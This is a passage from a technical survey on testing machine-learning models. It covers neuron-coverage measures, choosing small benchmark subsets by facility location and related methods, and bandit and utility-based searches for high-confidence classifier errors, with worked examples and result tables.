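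Edits that caused errors raised coverage only slightly more than harmless edits did. For models that generate text one word at a time, the harmless edits raised the measure of outputs outside the training range by 21.6 percentage points, and the edits that caused errors raised it by 22.1. Across the measures, the average difference was about 0.3 points (Ren and colleagues report 0.32 in their main finding and 0.28 elsewhere). Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester.

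Coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared ordinary texts with sets made from slight variations on a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases for classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. It also ranked test sets correctly by category balance in 30 of 33 cases. Some of this was easy, because each case ranked three sets, and two of them were the same kind but different sizes. Any score that rises with the number of texts would put those two in the right order.

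Aghababaeyan and colleagues, by contrast, found a significant positive correlation between coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 comparisons. The two results are compatible because random samples from one dataset differ only slightly in variety, while thousands of separate texts are much more varied than thousands of near-copies. Coverage may reveal a test set full of duplicates without being precise enough to choose between two ordinary ones.

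Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for new failures. They started with 1,000 texts, altered them repeatedly and kept an altered text for further changes if it raised coverage. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

| Search method | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by outputs above the training range | 1,801 |
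| Guided by outputs outside the training range | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

With all three measures guiding the search, the share of texts that caused errors rose from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a relative increase of 29 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, but the results support a gain of 4.56 percentage points. However, each error-causing text was counted separately, and a search that keeps building on its earlier texts may find many versions of the same failure.

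Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the problem lies in measuring neurons one at a time, because the neurons in a layer work together and their combined outputs contain information that single neurons lack. Their measure, neural coverage, is based on how these outputs vary together. They report that it correlates with both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal faults, in experiments on nine networks for images, text and other data.

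Ren and colleagues did not find the same benefit in their language models. Adding the texts that caused errors lowered the neural coverage score in every reported case. The score depends on variance, which falls when new texts are close to the average. Because adding texts can lower the score, the usual guarantee for greedy selection does not apply. A modified version skips texts that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order in which texts are added.

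### Missing combinations and rotated digits

Cody and colleagues present the clearest evidence in favour of coverage. They trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on the same kind of digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They split the rotated images into those whose pairs of feature values all occurred in the upright data and those with at least one pair that did not.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | No missing pairs | At least one missing pair |
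|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the classifier did worse on images with a missing pair. At 45 degrees, a tester could expect to find 82 mistakes in 100 of these images, compared with 51 in 100 images with no missing pairs. All the images in each row have the same rotation, so the angle alone cannot explain the difference.

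Cody and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as coverage falls, and say this refutes earlier claims that coverage has no correlation with errors on natural inputs. The evidence for this is weaker. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, the share of pairs from the upright data that were missing from the rotated data rose from 4 to 28 per cent, but the study used only seven angles, and rotation could easily have caused both the missing pairs and the mistakes. The uncovered images in the table are defined by pairs in the rotated data that were new to the classifier, and the share of these pairs stayed between 5 and 10 per cent, with no clear trend.

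The accuracy gap also depends on how finely the tester defines coverage. Cody and colleagues tried marking an image as uncovered if any image in the same autoencoder region had a missing pair. This made the gap much smaller, and at 75 and 90 degrees the classifier did slightly better on the uncovered images.

A practical drawback of using this method to choose tests is that two of the four features, the digit and its closed loop, depend on the correct label. Cody and colleagues knew the digits because they had rotated labelled images. A tester with unlabelled photographs would have to get them labelled before finding out which ones have missing pairs. Even then, the classifier may misread an image with no missing pairs, as it did for 79 per cent of such images at 90 degrees.

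### Inputs that inflate the score

A tester can raise some coverage scores by adding inputs that no user would send. For example, images of random static may push neurons to outputs that never occurred in training. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues explain that measures based on a network's internal activity count both valid and invalid inputs, so inputs unlike the training data can inflate the scores. The filter in Dola and colleagues' measure is meant to prevent this.

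Inflated coverage scores can also create a misleading correlation with failures. If a researcher gradually replaces ordinary photographs in a test set with adversarial ones, both the coverage score and the number of mistakes are likely to rise, even if the score doesn't help choose among ordinary photographs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that several earlier studies found a positive correlation when the test sets included adversarial inputs, but no significant correlation with natural inputs alone.

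The harmless edits in Ren and colleagues' experiment are a useful control. They raised the measure of outputs outside the training range by 19 to 22 percentage points, depending on the type of model, without causing any errors. The texts that did cause errors raised it by a similar amount, which would have looked like strong evidence that the measure detects failures if there had been no control.

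### Disagreements about what a fault is

The two sets of photographs from the start of this section rank differently depending on the definition of a fault.

| What counts as a fault | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong answer | 20 | 6 |
| Each cluster of similar wrong answers | 1 | 3 |
| Each right answer that a deliberate edit makes wrong | 0 | 0 |

The cluster figures are based on the assumption that each kind of photograph forms one cluster. Ren and colleagues use the last definition, so their experiment concerns sensitivity to small edits and does not show whether coverage helps find the mistakes a model makes on ordinary requests.

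Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a link between diversity and clusters but not between diversity and wrong answers because the two measures define failure differently. This difference may also explain part of the disagreement with Cody and colleagues, who count every misread digit separately. Thousands of digits could be misread for the same reason, such as being sideways, so a set that finds many more of these mistakes may still reveal only one failure mode.

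Abbasishahkoo and colleagues took their definition of a fault from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, so that definition doesn't explain why the two studies' results for surprise coverage conflict. The studies do differ in whether they hold the size of the test set fixed. The comparisons at equal size are the relevant ones for a tester who can judge only 200 inputs and has to choose which.

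## Choosing a small set of prompts or benchmarks by facility location

Most coverage scores poorly predict which of two equally large test sets will reveal more failures, but their formulas can also be used to choose a few prompts whose results predict the results on the rest of a benchmark suite. Developers run the same large suites on every new model and would like to estimate the results without running every prompt.

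*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) divides the task into two steps. The developer chooses a subset of questions, then uses a new model's answers to them to predict its score on the full benchmark. The prediction may be the share of correct answers, or it may come from a formula fitted to source models, which are models that have already answered every question. A good formula can make up for an odd choice of questions, so a difference between two methods' results may be due more to their formulas than to their subsets.

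### Anchor points

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) chooses questions by a median method that ignores their content. For every pair of questions, it calculates the correlation between the source models' confidence in the correct answers. The distance between the two questions is 1 minus this correlation. If the models that do well on one question also do well on the other, the distance is small and running both adds little information. K-medoids, a standard clustering algorithm, then looks for the best k questions under the median objective.

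Each chosen question, or anchor point, then counts in proportion to the number of questions nearest to it. Suppose three anchor points represent 500, 300 and 200 questions, and a new model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to their correct answers. Its predicted score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67.

Vivek and colleagues tried this on six language-classification datasets with 87 combinations of model and prompt, using ten as sources and ranking the other 77. With 1 to 30 questions, rankings from anchor points had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with those from the full dataset, compared with 0.53 for random questions. Running k-medoids on general-purpose text embeddings instead gave an average of 0.33, well below random choice.

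They conclude that similar meaning is often a poor sign of similar performance. Their example comes from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Of the six subjects they compared, high-school physics and college physics shared the most vocabulary, yet questions from the two were often not neighbours when compared by models' results.

### Choosing prompts from their text

A new benchmark has no past results, so Yao and colleagues returned to using text. Their method chooses k prompts from a suite of n in six steps.

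1. Join each prompt to its reference answer, or to whatever the graders use instead, such as the tests for a program or the actions expected of an agent.
2. Turn each combined text into an embedding.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair and replace negative values with zero.
4. Set the similarity of prompts from different benchmarks to zero.
5. For each prompt, keep only the αn/k highest similarities (rounded up) and set the rest to zero.
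6. Choose k prompts with the greedy algorithm for facility location.

The developer has to choose α. With α = 1 and a budget of 80 prompts from a suite of 61,498, each prompt keeps 769 neighbours, the number each chosen prompt would represent if the suite were divided equally among the 80.

The fifth step, keeping only each prompt's nearest neighbours, remedies saturation. Suppose 1,000 prompts form ten groups of 100, with a similarity of 0.8 within a group and 0.5 between groups. A prompt from any group scores 530 on its own, and a prompt from a second group adds only 30. A bland prompt with a similarity of 0.54 to everything would score 540, so the greedy algorithm would start with it, although it represents no group well. If each prompt keeps only its 100 nearest neighbours, a prompt from any new group adds 80 and the bland one adds almost nothing. If too few neighbours are kept, each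 prompt covers only a handful of others, nearly all candidates have the same gain, and the order of selection becomes largely arbitrary.

The fourth step keeps a prompt in one benchmark from serving prompts in another. Yao and colleagues added it to keep the choices from piling up in one benchmark, a real risk when MMLU has 14,042 prompts and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has 30. The step helped, but facility location without it still beat random choice comfortably at every budget. It also doesn't guarantee each benchmark a place, because a prompt from AIME 2025 can add at most 30 to the objective, while a prompt from MMLU can add far more.

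### Results with 80 prompts

The suite's 35 benchmarks cover five capabilities: agentic tool use, coding, following instructions, knowledge and mathematics. The 18 models include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since overtaken by newer models. In each of three rounds, Yao and colleagues used 12 models to choose α and the other 6 to measure the error. The selection therefore uses some model results, though far fewer than anchor points need.

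A model's estimated score on a benchmark is the plain average over the chosen prompts from that benchmark. The capability error is the gap between the estimated and true scores for a capability, as a share of the true score, averaged over models and capabilities. If a model's true score in coding is 60 and the estimate is 51, its error in coding is 0.15. The overall error is calculated the same way, using the average score over all benchmarks.

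| Method | Capability error, 80 prompts | Capability error, 200 prompts | Overall error, 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.050 |
| Random choice | 0.213 | 0.174 | 0.084 |
| k-means clustering, same embeddings | 0.254 | 0.141 | 0.080 |
| Best determinant-based method overall | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.077 |
| Centre method, same embeddings | 0.290 | 0.150 | 0.139 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.693 |

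Facility location had the lowest capability error at 80 prompts by a clear margin, but an error of 14 per cent is still large for comparing two good models. The difference from random choice is about twice its standard error if the two errors are independent. Facility location also did best at nearly every other budget from 70 to 200 prompts, which is reassuring, but those results come from the same suite and 18 models.

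The centre method does badly with 80 prompts, probably because it tends to select unusual ones, and a plain average counts these as much as typical prompts. Weighting each prompt by the number of prompts it represents, as Vivek and colleagues do, might reduce the error.

Random choice may also be a weak baseline here. A uniform sample of 80 prompts from the whole suite would contain about 18 from MMLU and would almost always contain none from AIME 2025. Drawing two or three prompts at random from every benchmark would be a fairer comparison, but none of the twelve methods that Yao and colleagues tested against facility location does this. Their averages also exclude benchmarks with no chosen prompt, so the error for a subset may not reflect everything the subset leaves out.

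These results seem to conflict with the failure of text embeddings in Vivek and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that the earlier study chose questions within a single dataset, where the texts are all of one kind and an embedding has to capture subtle differences in difficulty. In a suite of 35 benchmarks, it already helps to distinguish programming tasks from history questions. The alternative that Yao and colleagues tested, embeddings learned from models' answers, was also weaker. They had only 18 models to learn from, and the resulting similarities changed a lot with the choice of models. For one benchmark, similarities from different groups of models had a rank correlation of just 0.30.

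A prompt's text still seems to be a better guide to its subject than to its difficulty. Yao and colleagues also ranked whole benchmarks by how much each adds to the ones before it, using only text. MMLU came first. MMLU-Pro, a harder test in the same style, came 25th out of 35 because MMLU already covered its topics. A developer who needs to know how well a model answers harder questions would probably want MMLU-Pro ranked much higher.

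### Choosing whole benchmarks

Smola uses facility location to choose whole benchmarks, measuring how well each benchmark is predicted by its best proxy among the chosen ones, based on earlier models' scores. Explained variance, an alternative objective, measures how well all the chosen benchmarks together predict each benchmark. If facility location uses squared correlations, its value can never exceed explained variance, because a joint prediction can always give zero weight to every benchmark except the best proxy.

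Smola compares these two with entropy and mutual information, which are objectives used in sensor placement. Entropy, a determinant-based measure of diversity, is largest when the chosen benchmarks are hard to predict from one another. Mutual information measures how much the chosen benchmarks' scores reveal about the others. Smola gives a small example in which both lead to poor choices. The suite has three near-identical chemistry tests, two benchmarks weakly related to them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing.

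Facility location first picks a chemistry test, which represents the other two, and then the average, which represents both of its parts. Entropy also picks a chemistry test first, but then picks the outlier, which that test predicts worst and which represents no other test. Mutual information picks the average first, and its third choice is a second chemistry test, which adds almost nothing.

The main experiment uses eleven tables of scores from public sources. In each trial, Smola chose benchmarks using nine-tenths of the models, then predicted the remaining models' scores on the other benchmarks. The accuracy measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than each benchmark's average among the models used to choose benchmarks. The results below are for five chosen benchmarks on the four main tables.

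| Table of scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: 57 subjects, complete | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB: 56 tasks for embedding models, 77% complete | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| MERGED: 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, 31% complete | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress: 49 benchmarks, 34% complete | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

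Across all eleven tables and three budgets, facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. It was also significantly better than entropy in 15. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, but never by more than 0.005. Smola recommends facility location because it predicts almost as well, has the greedy guarantee and produces choices that a person can check.

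On MMLU, for example, it chose the same five subjects in all 50 trials. Professional psychology was the best proxy for 27 other subjects, a "miscellaneous" category for 21 and elementary mathematics for four. The last two, college mathematics and abstract algebra, were proxies for no other subject and were chosen because the first three covered them worst. Facility location can thus select outliers once it has covered most of the other items, provided that each outlier carries enough weight. Here every subject had equal weight, regardless of how many questions it had.

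Facility location has the largest advantage over random choice when the chosen set is very small. On MTEB, it leads by 0.157 with one benchmark, but with five the lead falls to 0.023 and is no longer significant. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so its scores on almost any five give a fair idea of its scores on the rest.

On BenchPress, no method was significantly better than random choice at any budget, and with five benchmarks random choice had the highest average. Too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably. Based on those estimates, the five benchmarks chosen by explained variance should have reached an R² of 0.756, but they reached −0.085. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), the paper behind BenchPress, lists missing scores and a lack of closely related benchmarks among the possible reasons some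 benchmarks are hard to predict.

An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when the budget was small. But all the benchmarks tie exactly for entropy's first choice, and the selection had depended on rounding errors. Once Smola broke the tie by explained variance, entropy did better than mutual information with one MMLU subject. Meanwhile, Yao and colleagues had found that facility location matched or beat both on most budgets. Smola adopted their version and withdrew the earlier advice.

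### Benchmarks missing from the demand set

Smola's most important result for failure modes concerns benchmarks excluded before selection. Smola removed one group of related benchmarks at a time, such as one of MTEB's seven task types, chose five benchmarks from the rest, and predicted scores on the removed group.

On MTEB, facility location predicted the missing group with an R² of 0.668, while random choice reached 0.676. On MERGED the figures were 0.284 and 0.283, but the uncertainty (about 0.18 either way) is too large to rule out a real difference. Two other tables also showed no significant difference. Facility location beat random choice slightly on two tables, by 0.015 on MMLU and by 0.025 on a set of 62 benchmarks from an older leaderboard. Smola attributes this to a general ability that links all the groups in those tables.

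In another version of the test, the objective included the missing group in the demand set, but the method still could not choose from it. The R² on MTEB rose to 0.707. A developer therefore benefits from including a kind of task in the demand set even without running any of those tasks, but needs earlier models' scores on them.

With an R² of 0.668, the chosen benchmarks predict a good deal about a missing group, but no better than five benchmarks picked at random. These scores are averages over whole benchmarks, and such averages tend to rise and fall with general ability. A specific failure, such as mistaking black cats for dogs, may be much less closely tied to general ability.

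### A good estimate that misses a failure

Suppose a suite has 1,000 questions about medicine doses. The model gets 540 of 600 routine questions right and 273 of 390 harder ones. The other ten give the patient's weight in pounds, and the model gets all ten wrong. Its overall score is 81.3 per cent.

A developer chooses 50 questions, 30 routine and 20 harder, and the model gets 27 and 14 of them right. The estimated accuracy is 41 out of 50, or 82 per cent, which is within a percentage point of the truth. The subset is excellent by the standards of this research, but it contains no questions in pounds. A developer who compares subsets by their error would hardly notice the omission, because even a perfect estimate for the other 990 questions would differ from the accuracy on the full set by only 0.8 points.

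Facility location may select such a subset. Suppose the ten questions in pounds have a similarity of 0.3 to the nearest chosen question, and adding one of them would raise this to 0.9. The gain is 10 × 0.6 = 6. Another routine question that raises the similarity of all 600 routine questions by 0.02 gains 12, so the greedy algorithm picks that question instead. A random subset of 50 would include at least one question in pounds about 40 per cent of the time. If the embedding barely reflects units, the ten questions will already have a high similarity to a chosen question, and adding one of them will gain even less.

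Vivek and colleagues report a real case of this. They used 30 anchor points to predict how Falcon-7B would classify the other 842 sentences in a dataset, and 92 per cent of the predictions were right. Some of the errors fell in a small, sparse region of the data that the anchor points represented badly. Changing the random seed or the number of anchor points did not help. Vivek and colleagues warn that small test sets risk excluding minorities in the data, such as languages with few speakers.

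### Questions that divide the models

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) scores each question by how much the source models disagree on it and selects the questions with the highest scores. A question that every model answers the same way cannot help tell a strong model from a weak one, so Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues reject the idea that the chosen questions should represent the rest.

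The score adds up the highest probability that any model gives each possible answer, then divides by the number of options. The division doesn't change the ranking if every question has the same number of options. Before dividing, the sum is 1 if three models are all certain of A, and 3 if one is certain of A, another of B and the third of C.

Rubinstein and colleagues support this with a theorem about a related measure of disagreement. For a source model picked at random, the information that its answer to one question gives about its accuracy equals the disagreement among the models on that question. The proof assumes that no two models have the same accuracy, so knowing a model's accuracy identifies the model. A question that separates models scoring 70.0 and 70.1 per cent can therefore count as much as one that separates models scoring 40 and 90 per cent. The theorem also applies to one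 question at a time, so it does not penalise choosing two questions that divide the models in the same way.

The method nevertheless works well in their tests. They used 382 source models to choose 100 MMLU questions and predicted the scores of about 40 newer models.

| Questions | Prediction | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Share of correct answers | 3.45 |
| Random | Formula fitted to the models' full outputs | 1.81 |
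| Most disagreement | Formula fitted to the models' full outputs | 1.07 |

The formula accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over simple random testing, and the choice of questions for about one-third. Bowyer and colleagues similarly found that a better formula greatly improved anchor points with the same questions.

The fitted formula may also explain much of the conflict with Yao and colleagues, who found variety more useful than difficulty. They averaged the results on the chosen prompts, so the prompts had to be typical. A formula trained on hundreds of models can convert a score of 30 per cent on the most divisive questions into an estimate of 65 per cent on the whole benchmark. But this approach needs many source models, and Yao and colleagues had 18. With 30 source models, DISCO's ranking had a correlation of 0.844 with the true one, worse than the 0.916 from counting correct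 answers to 100 random questions. With 100 source models, DISCO's correlation rose to 0.969.

DISCO also requires a fixed list of possible answers and the probability that the model gives each, which rules out translation, summaries and most other open-ended work. Rubinstein and colleagues warn that a new type of model could make DISCO's predictions less accurate. They cite earlier research in which such methods became much less accurate when the tested models were better than the source models. In their own test, DISCO lost little accuracy on newer models, but the test covered only models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with at most 72 billion parameters.

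Because DISCO selects questions on which the source models disagree, it is better suited to finding weaknesses that distinguish models than those they share. If every source model confidently gives the same wrong dose for a weight in pounds, the question gets the lowest possible disagreement score, the same as a question that every model answers correctly, and DISCO would drop both. It would keep the dosing question if only some models made the mistake.

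### How few questions can rank two models

A small subset that estimates benchmark scores with a low average error can still put two models in the wrong order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores must be on the full benchmark for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. They used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on three other benchmarks.

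With ten questions, even the best method, anchor points, could detect a gap only if it was at least about 3 percentage points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, and 6 or more on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. Random choice needed a gap of 20 points on MMLU. By about 250 questions, random choice was competitive with every other method on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could detect gaps of 2 points or less.

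Developers often compare models whose scores are closer than those of a random pair from a leaderboard. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, but 51 per cent of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 questions, most methods still needed a gap of 2 points.

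Adding questions helped anchor points less than it helped the other methods, and at 1,000 questions anchor points were the least reliable. Yauney and colleagues suspect that the weights are the cause. When they chose 1,000 anchor points from MMLU-Pro, 47 per cent of them represented only themselves, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all the questions. A model's luck on a few heavily weighted questions could then swing its score. *SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper decline in accuracy. On MMLU, the average error from anchor points rose from 1.96 percentage points with 80 questions to 7.89 with 100. The paper's own method, which learns the weights directly and replaces the least useful questions as it goes, had an error of 0.84 with 100 questions.

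Correcting the error with pounds would raise the score on the 1,000 dosing questions by one percentage point. Retraining usually changes some other answers too, and those changes could easily hide such a small gain, even if the subset included one of the ten questions. Running all ten separately would be better, but the developer would already have to know about the problem.

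## Choosing inputs to reveal confident mistakes

A developer who doesn't yet suspect a problem with pounds can still search for failures by using the result of each test to choose the next one. Several research groups have designed such searches for classifiers. The tester starts with a large pool of unlabeled inputs. The classifier gives each input a label and a confidence score, and the tester can ask the oracle for a limited number of correct labels, one at a time.

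Low-confidence mistakes are fairly easy to guard against, because a person can check every input the classifier is unsure about. These searches therefore keep only inputs above a confidence threshold, usually 0.65 for two classes. They also keep only inputs the classifier has assigned to one critical class, where a wrong label would have serious consequences. If the critical class is "dog", the pool includes a black cat labelled "dog" with confidence 0.9, but not a white dog labelled "cat".

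### One point for each mistake

Lakkaraju and colleagues give the tester one point for each unknown unknown, minus a penalty for the oracle's time. The penalty is always 0.2 for photographs, so a mistake scores 0.8 and a correct prediction scores −0.2. For text, the penalty increases with length.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a four-step search that depends on two assumptions. Unknown unknowns that come from biased training data must occur close together, and the available features must distinguish those clusters from the rest of the pool. If either assumption fails, the researchers expect no search to do better than a blind one.

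1. Divide the pool into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores.
2. Query one input from each group.
3. Calculate each group's average points so far and add a bonus, which is larger for groups with few queries.
4. Query a random input from the group with the highest total, then return to step 3.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The bonus stops the search from abandoning a group after one unlucky draw. Unlike a slot machine's payouts, a group's mistakes run out, so the algorithm gives older results less weight as the group shrinks.

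In the experiment with black dogs and cats of other colours, the critical class was "cat". Three of the groups contained white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs respectively. The search soon queried the white cats less, which the classifier mostly labelled correctly. It queried white chihuahuas until none were left and often returned to the brown dogs.

A developer would probably have understood the problem after seeing only some of the chihuahuas. Bansal and Weld object that, with a fixed reward, a search gains as much from another copy of a known mistake as from a new kind. In their version of the experiment, the training data had no black cats and "dog" was the critical class. Most of the first five mistakes found by the best bandit strategy were mackerel tabbies (striped cats) photographed near a cage. Lakkaraju and colleagues had themselves suggested that some kinds of mistake could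 lose value once the search had found enough examples.

Nobody had deliberately created the weakness on tabbies that the search found, because Bansal and Weld had removed only cats that crowd workers rated as entirely black.

### Rewarding mistakes for what they cover

Bansal and Weld replace the fixed reward with a version of the facility-location objective. In the ordinary version, every test can serve the inputs around it. In theirs, only a test that reveals a mistake can do so, and each input counts in proportion to the classifier's confidence. If Q is the set of queried inputs and S the mistakes among them,

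U(Q) = the sum, over every input x in the pool, of c(x) × the largest s(x, q) among the mistakes q in S,

where c(x) is the confidence and s(x, q) the similarity. The utility is 0 until the search finds a mistake. For the similarity they use e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance and σ controls how quickly the credit fades. The tester has to choose σ, which works like a soft coverage radius.

On the line of eight inputs, suppose the classifier's confidence is always 0.9 and the similarity is 1 within a distance of 2 and 0 beyond it. Mistakes at 2 and 3 cover five inputs and score 4.5. Mistakes at 2 and 10 cover seven and score 6.3. A simple count of mistakes would give both pairs a score of 2. A mistake at 20 would add only 0.9, because no other input is near it. Bansal and Weld intended isolated mistakes to add less, since a mistake in a crowded area is likely to affect more users, but this means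 that a rare mistake that could kill someone would also add very little.

"Coverage" means something different here than in radius coverage, where a passing test stands for its neighbours. Bansal and Weld assume that a known mistake helps a developer understand how the classifier behaves nearby. The formula gives a mistake credit for covering all similar inputs, including those the classifier gets right, but gives a passing test no credit. They acknowledge that correct predictions could help show where a weak area ends.

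The search doesn't know in advance which inputs are mistakes, so it multiplies each candidate's possible gain by an estimated chance of error.

| Query | Chance of a mistake | Coverage gain if it is one | Expected coverage gain | Expected number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

B scores higher on the coverage utility, but a search that counts mistakes would select A, because ten queries like A would find four mistakes on average and ten like B would find one. B's advantage also depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate. If B's real chance of error is 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected gain falls to 0.15 and A is the better choice on both measures.

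Bansal and Weld estimate these chances from clusters of similar inputs. Their best version starts from the classifier's own confidence and updates the estimate after each query in a cluster:

new estimate = (λ × starting estimate + mistakes found) / (λ + queries made).

With λ = 2 and a starting estimate of 0.2, one mistake in three queries raises the estimate to (0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.28. A larger λ would make the estimate move more slowly from its starting value.

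### Why the greedy guarantee does not apply

The utility is submodular, so a greedy search would reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible score if the locations of all the mistakes were known. In practice they aren't known, and a query on a promising input gains nothing if the classifier is right about it. An unlucky search could use all its queries without finding a mistake, so Bansal and Weld offer no worst-case guarantee.

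A weaker guarantee is sometimes available. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) prove that a greedy search can compete with the best possible strategy when both must make each choice without knowing its result in advance. Their proof requires diminishing returns in expected gains, meaning that a query's expected gain never grows as the search collects more results.

The search for mistakes can easily violate this condition. Suppose a query has a 0.1 chance of revealing a mistake, which would add a gain of 1, so its expected gain is 0.1. If the search then finds a mistake nearby, overlap reduces the query's possible gain to 0.5, but its chance of revealing a mistake rises to 0.6, so its expected gain rises to 0.3. The guarantee would hold if mistakes occurred independently with known probabilities, but then finding one mistake would not help predict others.

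Bansal and Weld therefore tested the search by experiment, comparing it with the bandit and with a greedy search that knew every mistake's location.

| Task | Gain in utility over the bandit | Share of the informed search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences about films | 24% | 63% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Book reviews, after training on electronics reviews | 42% | 74% |
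| Cats and dogs, with no black cats in training | 46% | 48% |

On average, the search reached 60.9 per cent of the informed search's utility. Bansal and Weld call the informed search a tractable upper bound, but it is greedy too and may miss the best set of queries, so the search's share of the true maximum could be lower.

The gains over the bandit are less impressive than they look, because the comparison uses a utility that the bandit does not optimise. Simply querying the inputs with the lowest confidence above the threshold also beat the bandit.

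### A rerun with the opposite result

In Bansal and Weld's experiments, their search beat querying the least certain inputs on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette repeated the comparison with the data that Bansal and Weld had released and got the opposite result on all four, even though they used Bansal and Weld's own utility as the score.

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
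| Inputs | Test sets of up to 5,000 | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 from each dataset |
| Queries | 50 | 100 |
| Image classifier | Two convolutional and three linear layers | Eight convolutional and two linear layers |

Maurer and Bennette name negative reviews as the critical class in two of the text datasets, while Bansal and Weld treat the positive class as critical throughout.

The larger budget could explain part of the conflict. A tester who labels 100 inputs out of 1,000 will probably find enough mistakes that most of the pool is near one, and the least certain inputs contain the most mistakes. But the least-certain method also did well on this utility in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020), where each search made only 50 queries from 2,000 inputs. The two reruns share two authors, who were proposing rival methods,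 but their 1,000 repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation.

Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the utility itself, which multiplies the credit by the confidence of the inputs around a mistake, not by the confidence of the mistake. A mistake made with confidence 0.66 can earn about 9.5 if ten very similar inputs have confidence 0.95, while one made with confidence 0.95 in an empty part of the pool earns about 1. A search meant to find confident mistakes can therefore score well by collecting less confident ones in crowded areas.

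### Mistakes that the confidence score predicts

A confidence of 0.7 means that about three in ten such predictions should be wrong. If a tester checks 50 of them and finds 15 mistakes, the confidence scores are accurate, and a user can plan for the 30 per cent error rate. Maurer and Bennette argue that the tester should instead look for overconfidence, where mistakes occur more often than the scores imply.

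They measure success by the standardised discovery ratio,

discovery ratio = mistakes found / the sum of (1 − c) over the queried inputs.

The 15 mistakes above give a ratio of 15/15 = 1. If the tester instead queries 50 inputs with confidence 0.95 and finds five mistakes, the number expected from the scores is 2.5, so the ratio is 5/2.5 = 2. The second search finds a third as many mistakes but shows that the confidence scores are wrong.

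A classifier's confidence scores can be accurate on average even if it has a serious failure region. Suppose it labels 1,000 photographs "dog" with confidence 0.95 and gets 50 wrong, all of them black cats. Random queries will give a discovery ratio of about 1. A search that learns to query black cats and checks 20 of them will find 20 mistakes where the scores predict one, for a ratio of 20. The ratio therefore rewards a search for finding the region, but also for staying there, because it counts every mistake equally even when they are all alike.

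To encourage variety as well, Maurer and Bennette combine a reward for each mistake with a penalty for distance. For a pool of n inputs,

W(Q) is the sum of log(1/(1 − c(q))) over the mistakes q in S, minus 1/n times the sum, over every input x in the pool, of the distance from x to the nearest mistake in S.

Subtracting the mean distance is the median objective, with the discovered mistakes as facilities. The reward for a mistake is based on how many queries a tester would need to find one at the same confidence. If the classifier's confidence is accurate, this number averages 1/(1 − c) at confidence c, which is about 2.9 at 0.65 and 20 at 0.95. Maurer and Bennette use its logarithm to keep the search from favoring extremely rare mistakes, so the reward is 1.05 at confidence 0.65 and 3.00 at 0.95.

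The logarithm makes the reward favour the least certain inputs when the confidence scores are accurate. A query at 0.65 then has an expected reward of 0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37, and one at 0.95 has an expected reward of 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.15. The query at 0.95 has the higher expected reward only if more than about 12 per cent of the predictions at that level are wrong, which is roughly two and a half times the rate that the scores predict. Without the logarithm, the expected reward would be 1 at every level of confidence if the scores were accurate, and would exceed 1 only where the classifier was overconfident.

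The search chooses the query with the highest expected utility. It estimates the chance of error with a logistic regression that it refits after every query. Until it has seen both a mistake and a correct prediction, it uses 1 − c instead.

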